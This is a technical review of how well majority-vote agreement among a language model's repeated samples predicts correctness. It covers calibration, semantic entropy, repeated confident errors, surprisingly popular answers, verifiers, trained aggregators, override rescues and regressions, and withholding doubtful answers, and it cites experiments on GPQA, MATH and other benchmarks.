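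The three rows for mini differ by as much as 0.3, so small differences in the table mean little. For the full GPT-4.1, Ding gives a 95% interval of 40% to 56% for the error rate at high agreement. With overall accuracy held at 48%, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.6. The figures in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* give similar ratios at 75% agreement, about 1.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.9 for Llama 3 8B.

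Low agreement was stronger evidence that a vote was wrong than high agreement was that a vote was right. When fewer than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples matched, the vote was right about 35% of the time, corresponding to a likelihood ratio of 0.57. High agreement was weak evidence because it occurred in 77% of GPT-4.1's votes on GPQA.

On 28% of the GPQA questions, every person who tested GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement on the vote, but at most 30% of their samples were correct. This happened even though they wrote their own prompts, which suggests that the errors were not just bad luck in sampling. Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate a model's answers without making them more accurate, but did not test this.

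### Limits of the coursework data

The participants may have shared code or discussed the assignment, so their results may not be fully independent. Nobody recorded the exact model versions or when the runs took place. Some GPQA questions also seem ambiguous or seem to have a wrong answer key, which would make correct votes look like confident errors.

To address the missing versions, Ding repeated part of the comparison in May 2026 with recorded versions, one fixed prompt, 48 GPQA questions and 20 samples per question. The full GPT-4.1 and mini both got 48% of the votes right, but the full model averaged 89% agreement and mini 82%. This supports the finding that the full model was more consistent without being more accurate. The repeat was too small to confirm that the full model's agreement was also worse at ranking questions.

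### Shuffled options and a second provider

Ding tested how much of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions by putting the options of 48 GPQA questions in two new random orders and drawing 50 samples for each. Mini's majority answer was the same option, regardless of its position, on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the full GPT-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, although an even spread would give 25%. High agreement under one option order is therefore weak evidence that the model would choose the same option under another.

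Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and the full model's from 46% to 39%. A preference for certain positions doesn't easily explain this fall. The correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters before shuffling, and random shuffling keeps them roughly even, so such a preference should help about as often as it hurts. The fall could be due to chance, since the intervals for mini overlap, or to a mistake in tracking where the correct answers had moved.

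Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average agreement, at 94%, but its voted answer was right on 58% of questions, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On questions where a model's agreement was at least 80%, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%. The likelihood ratios for that level of agreement are about 1.3 for Opus and 2.3 for Sonnet.

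Ding describes this check as exploratory, and the difference in accuracy is about two questions. Ding could not control the temperature or confirm that the samples were independent. The scores are also surprisingly low. In Althoubi's experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 63% on all of GPQA Diamond with thinking on, more than Opus 4.7 scored here. The 48 questions may be unusually hard, or the procedure may have understated the Claude models' ability.

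Models from both providers made some of the same confident errors. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with the 38% expected if their wrong choices were unrelated. With Opus in place of Sonnet, they did so on 6 of 12 (50%), which could be chance.

### Lucky guesses limit the ranking

Agreement usually separates correct answers from incorrect ones better on open-ended mathematics than on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi found AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 for the Qwen3 models, and 0.61 to 0.80 on GPQA across all eight models in the study.

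Althoubi attributes part of the difference to lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. If its accuracy is $a$ and a guess is right with probability $c$, then

$$a = K + (1-K)c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Google's Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA, where $c$ is 0.25, so $K$ is 0.18. By this estimate, 47% of its correct answers came from knowledge and 53% from guessing. A perfect signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one but could not separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so its AUROC would be $0.47 + 0.53/2$, or about 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, below even this reduced limit.

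The limit assumes that models guess evenly when they don't know the answer. When models strongly prefer particular wrong answers, as on question B, agreement can be a worse way to rank answers.

### When the share is a probability

A high AUROC does not show that the share of matching samples equals the probability that the answer is correct, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The share also depends on the temperature. If a model answers a yes-or-no question in one token and gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1, then "yes" gets 69% of the votes in a large sample at temperature 0.5 and 84% at 0.25. The majority answer is "yes" at all three temperatures, so its chance of being correct stays the same.

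When voters are independent and equally competent, the winning answer's share of the vote is usually lower than its chance of being correct. If 101 such voters are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the winning share is typically about 60%, but the majority is right 98% of the time. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* that in a very large crowd, the share is calibrated only if the voters are almost always right. On 39 sets of labels from human annotators, they found that vote shares were lower than accuracy on average, and the typical gap between the two was 12 percentage points.

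The theorem assumes that votes are independent once the correct answer is fixed, so it does not allow for some questions being harder than others. Hard questions can reverse the result. When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, that answer still wins a positive share of the votes, but the chance that a large vote is right is zero. On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 had an average agreement of 89% but was right 48% of the time.

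*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why some models are calibrated without being trained for it. Suppose a *base* model, which has learned only to predict text, gives its most common answer 70% of the time on each of a group of questions, but that answer is right for only 60% of them. Making every phrasing of the answer slightly less likely would improve the model's predictions, so training should already have made that change. The change is easy to learn only if the model can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. That is plausible for a trivia question, but less so for a problem that takes several steps to solve.

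The researchers tested this in more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Base models that answered directly, even small ones, were nearly always well calibrated. Models further trained to follow instructions were typically overconfident. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was nearly always right but often led the other answers by only a small margin.

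Models can stay calibrated after further training. OpenAI's *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes a test in which each model answered the same factual questions 100 times. For every model, accuracy rose with the share of attempts that gave the most common answer, and for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the two were roughly equal.

Calibration is an average over many questions, so even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 30% of the votes where its agreement is 70%. A rule for turning agreement into a probability may also fail on another model. Althoubi fitted formulas that combined agreement with five other signals. The formulas mostly kept their ranking ability when applied to a different model family, but one fitted on Gemma 3 had an average calibration error of 0.34 on Olmo 3, compared with 0.10 for one fitted on Olmo 3.

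### Semantic entropy

Counting matching answers is difficult when they are whole sentences. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Their method samples ten answers and uses a language model to check whether each answer implies another. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. If group $c$ has a share $p_c$ of the samples, the *semantic entropy* is

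$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. The main version uses the model's probabilities for the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counts worked about as well.

One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The correct answer is a protein variant called KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes answers G12D. If six of ten samples give G12C and four give G12D, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten give G12D, the entropy is zero and the method treats the wrong answer as reliable.

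Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it has learned a common misconception. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers of any kind, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. Since the test included consistent errors, semantic entropy probably does better on confabulations alone.

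On the two hypothetical questions, both agreement and semantic entropy make the wrong vote look more reliable. Entropy is lower on B, where the vote is wrong, than on A (1.19 versus 1.35).

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 samples. For each of four models, they built one pair of test sets from trivia questions and another from science questions. Both sets in a pair had the same number of wrong answers, but one set had only self-consistent errors and the other had only errors that varied between samples. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse, on the self-consistent ones.

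Most of that fall follows from the definition. Errors that repeat in 15 samples will nearly always repeat in the ten used to calculate entropy, so their entropy is close to zero. Entropy cannot be negative, and some correct answers vary between samples, so those that vary look less reliable than the errors.

Models are also less likely to recognize an error that they repeat, which does not follow from the definition of a self-consistent error. When Tan and colleagues asked each model whether its own answer was true, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 on errors that varied and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones.

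In Tan and colleagues' tests, larger models made far fewer errors overall of most kinds than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer. Checking for agreement would therefore miss a larger share of the larger models' errors.

The count of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5 in this study. If a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives one with probability 0.8 at temperature 1, it gives that answer with probability 0.94 at temperature 0.5. The chance that all 15 samples give that answer rises from about 4% to 40%. Some errors that count as self-consistent in this study would therefore vary across samples at temperature 1.

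Other studies also find many repeated errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that when all sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time in some data sets. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly with high confidence and resampled each one ten times at temperature 0.7. Models with training beyond text prediction repeated the same invented name or fact every time for 68% of these errors. The share would probably be lower if less confident errors were included.

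Questions about common misconceptions are hard for semantic entropy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that it had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA with five samples. Wrong answers varied more than right ones on average, but both varied too little for the difference to be of much use.

Changing the prompt may reveal some errors that repeated sampling misses. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes errors that change with the prompt from errors that persist, and notes that measuring uncertainty cannot deal with the persistent ones.

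### Deciding where to spend more samples

Agreement is more dependable for deciding when to stop sampling, because that requires predicting only the result of a larger vote. Ding simulated a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus formed. It used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50 and had the same error rate as the full vote. For mini with chain of thought, it used 82% fewer samples.

Agreement can also help people choose which answers to check, though how much it helps depends on the model. Suppose a reviewer checks every GPQA vote with less than 80% agreement. For the full GPT-4.1, the reviewer would check 23 of every 100 votes and find about 15 of the 52 errors, compared with 12 by checking the same number at random. For mini with chain of thought, the reviewer would check 41 of every 100 votes and find about 25 of the 42 errors, compared with 17 at random.

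In Ding's tests, no other signal predicted correctness clearly better than agreement. On 50 GPQA questions, mini's agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it assigned to its answer being true. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance.

Ding also simulated a system that accepted a cheaper model's answers when agreement was high and passed the other questions to a more expensive model. At best, its votes were right 36% of the time, compared with 34% when it passed on questions at random. Using GPT-4.1 mini for every question would have scored 40%, because the full GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than mini on these tests.

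## What information can correct a wrong majority

No rule that only counts votes can be right on every question. The argument has two premises:

1. Two questions can produce the same vote counts even though different answers are correct.
2. A rule that sees only the counts must treat both questions alike.

Suppose a model answers "yes" in 60 of 100 samples to each of two questions, and the correct answers are "yes" and "no". Any rule that uses only these counts will fail on at least one of the questions, because it treats them identically. Majority voting gets the second question wrong, and a rule that returns the less common answer gets the first wrong. Choosing at random doesn't help, since a rule that returns "yes" 70% of the time is right 70% of the time on the first question and only 30% of the time on the second.

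Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proved that a rule based only on votes and each voter's confidence cannot guarantee the correct answer, even when the voters reason perfectly. Doing better requires knowledge about the type of question or information beyond votes and confidence.

### Knowing the type of question

The two questions in the argument need not be equally common. For two-option questions with the same vote count, the best rule is to follow the majority if it is wrong on 20% of them and to reverse it if it is wrong on 80%.

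In the earlier mixed set, a very large vote is right when agreement is 85% and wrong when it is 60%. A rule that reverses every vote with less than 70% agreement would therefore be right on every question, while plain voting is right on only 60%.

Finding such a rule requires an answer key for similar questions, and the rule can fail badly on other types of question. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on yes-or-no questions. With 25 samples per question, GPT-OSS-120B's majority vote was right on about 9% of 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers kept questions that leading models got wrong. It was right on 80% of 100 factual questions from BoolQ. Reversing every vote would have scored about 91% on the exam questions and 20% on BoolQ.

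Knowing how accurate each voter is can help too. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that on questions with $K$ options, the best weight for a voter with accuracy $x$ is

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so the first can outvote five models like the second. The proof assumes that the voters are independent once the correct answer is fixed. If they are also equally accurate, their weights are equal and plain voting is the best possible rule. Ai and colleagues apply this result to repeated samples from one model, but when some questions are harder than others, such samples are not independent even once the correct answer is fixed. In the mixed set, the reversing rule does better than voting.

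Ai and colleagues also estimated the weights without an answer key, from how often the models agreed with one another. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, weighting the answers of four models raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.4%, but the best of the four scored 91.0% on its own.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Asking voters to predict how others will vote can provide information that the votes lack. Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who knew this expected most others to get it wrong, whereas those who answered yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them. On average, people therefore predicted a larger share of "yes" votes than there was. The *surprisingly popular* rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which here is "no".

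Prelec and colleagues illustrate the rule with a model of two questions, the Philadelphia question and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the model, voters know what share of people would answer yes if the statement were true and what share would if it were false. For Philadelphia, these shares are 95% and 67%. Each voter uses their own opinion as evidence about whether the statement is true. Someone who answers yes is 67% confident that it is true, so they predict a "yes" share of $0.67 \times 95\% + 0.33 \times 67\%$, or 86%.

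| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" share predicted by "yes" voters | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" share predicted by "no" voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidences are identical, but the predictions differ. "Yes" gets fewer votes than predicted for Philadelphia and more for Columbia, so the rule is right both times. The rule works because every prediction lies between the share of "yes" votes expected if the statement is true and the share expected if it is false. The actual share is at one end of that range, and an answer always gets more votes when it is correct than when it is not. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) describes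 the missing information as the votes people would have cast if another answer were true.

Across 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split.

The rule has been less successful in tests on language models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked each model what percentage of language models would answer yes. Depending on the model, the rule's accuracy ranged from 1.1 points below majority voting to 2.2 points above it on BoolQ, and from 2.3 points below to 5.2 above on the exam questions. With so few questions, none of these differences is clear evidence either way. An appendix reports large gains from the rule on the exam, but the results tables do not show them. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested the rule on 871 code-review items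 judged by four models and found it about one point less accurate than voting, a statistically significant difference.

In simulations by Ai and colleagues, four voters with accuracies from 60% to 90% scored 85.1% with majority voting and 79.9% with a version of the rule. That version replaces predictions about the question with the models' average agreement across many questions. It therefore cannot detect that a particular question is misleading, so the result provides little evidence about the original rule.

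The rule depends on a minority who know the answer and expect to be outvoted. Repeated samples from one model all come from the same parameters, so a sample that reaches the right answer may just have followed a luckier line of reasoning. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also collected votes and predictions in separate replies, so a right answer found while voting could not inform a prediction that others would miss it.

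### Running programs and checking proofs

A computer can check some answers without relying on a majority vote. If a model writes a program to solve a problem, the program's output depends on the calculation, not on how often the model gives an answer. A proof checker such as Lean goes further by checking every step of a formal proof, so one valid proof can settle a question no matter how many samples disagree.

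The weak point is translating the question into code or formal notation. In the Henry problem, a program that calculates 60 − 20 runs without error but returns the wrong answer, 40. Similarly, a formal proof can be valid but prove a different statement from the one the user intended.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested whether running a program adds information that a model's prediction of its output lacks. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, write programs for competition mathematics problems, then either ran the programs or asked the model to predict their outputs. Using the actual outputs changed 15 majority answers and raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Using the predicted outputs at the same threshold changed none. However, the 15 changes came from only five questions.

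### Trained verifiers

When no exact check exists, developers can train a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution is correct. The verifier can add information because its training includes solutions that someone has already marked as correct or incorrect.

Suppose a system discards the samples that a verifier rejects and takes a vote among the rest. On question B, the correct answer has a probability of 0.35 and the most common wrong answer 0.45. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, the probabilities that a sample gives each answer and is accepted are 0.315 and 0.09, so the correct answer wins. But if the verifier makes the same error as the model and accepts that wrong answer 80% of the time, the probabilities are 0.315 and 0.36, and the wrong answer still wins. To reverse the vote on B, the verifier's acceptance rate for the correct answer must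 be more than about 1.3 times its rate for this wrong one, which high average accuracy on other questions doesn't guarantee.

Another method, best-of-N, scores each solution with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. A rare answer can win this way, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose that 1% of samples are wrong but receive a higher score than any correct solution. The chance that at least one such sample appears, and therefore wins, is 8% with 8 samples, 47% with 64 and 99% with 500. Drawing more samples thus makes best-of-N more likely to return such an error, whereas a majority vote would almost never choose an answer this rare.

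Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, compared voting with best-of-N on four mathematics competitions of 30 problems each. They used eight samples at a time, too few to test how a reward model's mistakes grow with the number of samples. The table shows the results for samples from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode on. The table also includes a trained aggregator, a model that reads all eight solutions and writes its own solution.

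| Competition | One sample | Vote | Best-of-8 (72B reward model) | Trained aggregator | Correct answer among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 67.9% | 56.6% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| HMMT 2024 | 22.5% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 22.0% | 32.1% | 44.3% |

The reward model did worse than voting in three of the four competitions, although it was about forty times the size of the model that wrote the solutions. With thinking off, when single samples were right only 3% to 12% of the time, it outperformed voting in all four. On AIME 2024, it scored 26.3%, compared with 18.1% for voting. A reward model may therefore be most useful when the votes contain little information.

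### Models trained to combine solutions

Zhao and colleagues trained their aggregator, a version of Qwen3-1.7B, on about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. It received sets of eight solutions to each problem, wrote a final solution for each set, and received a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Only training required the answer key.

Accuracy depended on the mix of training examples. On AIME 2025, an untrained model with the same instructions scored 44.9%, slightly below voting. Training only on answer sets with a wrong majority raised this to 46.1%, but those sets contain no examples where the majority is right, so they don't teach the model when to keep the majority answer. Adding every set with a correct majority gave 46.7%. The best result, 50.0%, came from including one set with a correct majority for every two with a wrong one.

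When Zhao and colleagues trained the model that wrote the solutions on the same problems, its single-sample accuracy on AIME 2025 rose only from 35.7% to 37.2%, so more practice at mathematics does not explain the gain.

The aggregator helped most when the largest group of matching answers was small. When most of the eight solutions agreed, it did about as well as voting. It also beat voting on solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B, by 8.4 points on HMMT 2024 but only 0.8 on AIME 2024.

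Unlike a vote, an aggregator can return an answer that appears in none of the samples. In one example, it calculated the area of a region correctly although all eight solutions were wrong. Its written reasoning went back and forth between its own answer, 510, and the 508 in one of the solutions, so the same ability could also lead it to abandon a correct answer.

### Rescues and regressions

Any method that can replace the majority answer can also replace it when it is right. Ma and Zhang call every such replacement an *override*. It is a *rescue* if it changes a wrong answer to the correct one, and a *regression* if it changes the correct answer to a wrong one. Changing one wrong answer to another makes no difference to accuracy. With $R$ rescues and $D$ regressions in $N$ cases, the change in accuracy is

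$$\Delta A = \frac{R-D}{N}$$

The more accurate a vote is, the more right answers a reviewer can spoil. Suppose a vote is right on 80 of 100 questions. A reviewer who corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones gains 6 right answers and loses 8, so accuracy falls to 78%.

Ma and Zhang compared three sources of answers for overriding a vote, using 150 problems from five recent mathematics competitions. They tested three open models: DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. For each model, they first took a vote over 16 samples. They then collected eight more answers from further reasoning by the same model, from programs it wrote, or from a different model. They replaced the winning answer only if enough of the eight agreed on another one. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with separate results for different models that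 were more accurate than the first and those that were less accurate.

| Agreement required | Further reasoning | Programs | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +8.6 | −1.2 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | +5.0 | −0.7 |
| 7 of 8 | 0 | +2.5 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | +1.7 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

The researchers took three separate votes for each model and question, for a total of 1,350 cases. When five of the eight programs had to agree, the published rates correspond to 38 rescues and 9 regressions. Requiring six to agree removed all the regressions and left 35 rescues. Requiring all eight left 23 rescues, which came from only eight different questions.

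Further reasoning rarely changed the result. In 31% of the cases where the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new responses repeated the wrong answer, and in most of the other cases no answer reached five. Programs confirmed a wrong vote only 11% of the time and replaced it 20% of the time. Their main limitation was that many produced no usable output.

A more accurate model produced by far the most rescues, 122 against 6 regressions when five answers had to agree. But using that model alone was usually at least as good, and no pair of models was clearly better than its stronger member. For example, using eight Qwen3-30B responses to correct R1-8B raised accuracy from 69.6% to 83.6%. A vote over those eight responses alone scored 84.0%, so the 16 samples from R1-8B added nothing.

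Requiring more matching answers did not always make overrides more reliable. When seven answers matched, 84% of the more accurate model's overrides were rescues, compared with 54% when all eight matched, though the unanimous overrides came from only five questions. At every level of agreement, the effect of a less accurate model was too small to tell whether it helped or hurt.

### Having the right answer and choosing it

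In Ma and Zhang's tests, the majority answer was correct in 78.4% of cases, but coverage, the share of cases where the correct answer appeared at least once among the 16 samples, was 87.7%. A selector that always picked the correct answer when it was present would therefore have raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points. It would still have failed in most of the cases where the majority was wrong, because the correct answer was present in only 43% of them.

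In Zhao and colleagues' tests with thinking enabled, coverage was on average 12 points higher than voting accuracy. The trained aggregator improved on voting by 4 points, about a third of that difference.

Coverage can overstate a model's ability. If a model guesses at random on a four-option question, the correct answer will appear at least once in 16 samples 99% of the time, but the samples won't help identify it. The gap between coverage and majority-vote accuracy is more meaningful for open-ended problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

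In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) asked a model 99 times who wrote the novel *Intensity*. It answered Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, the correct author, 42 times. To choose better in such cases, they trained a small program on questions with known answers. It ranks the candidates by features such as their share of the votes, their length and how similar the reasoning behind them is. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and things, ranking 18 samples from Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate than voting over 99. On MATH-500, ranking did about as well as the other methods.

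In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a similar selector to choose among three small models' answers. Across four tests, it scored 8.1 points above a majority vote and 4.6 above the best single model. The training questions came from the same four tests, so the selector could learn which model to trust on each type of question. The result doesn't show how well it would do on types of question it wasn't trained on.

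### Withholding an answer

A system that cannot find the right answer may still detect that the majority answer is doubtful and decline to answer. Low agreement is one possible signal, but it misses errors that every sample repeats. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that on three sets of medical questions, all eight candidate answers agreed on 55% to 59% of questions, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set, MedXpertQA, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

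The study then searched for documents arguing against each unanimous answer and asked the question again with those documents in the prompt. On the first three sets, the majority changed for 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of the correct ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without documents changed none of the 746 answers tested, and irrelevant documents changed 1% of the wrong answers. The content of the documents therefore mattered more than the request to reconsider.

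The signal also depends on how easily a model changes its answer. Llama 3.1 8B changed 54% of its wrong unanimous answers, but also up to 28% of its correct ones.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and counter-evidence changes 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. A system that withholds every changed answer would withhold 30 errors and 34 correct answers, and would still release the other 120 errors. A physician who checked the 64 withheld answers would find 30 errors, compared with about 10 among 64 answers chosen at random.
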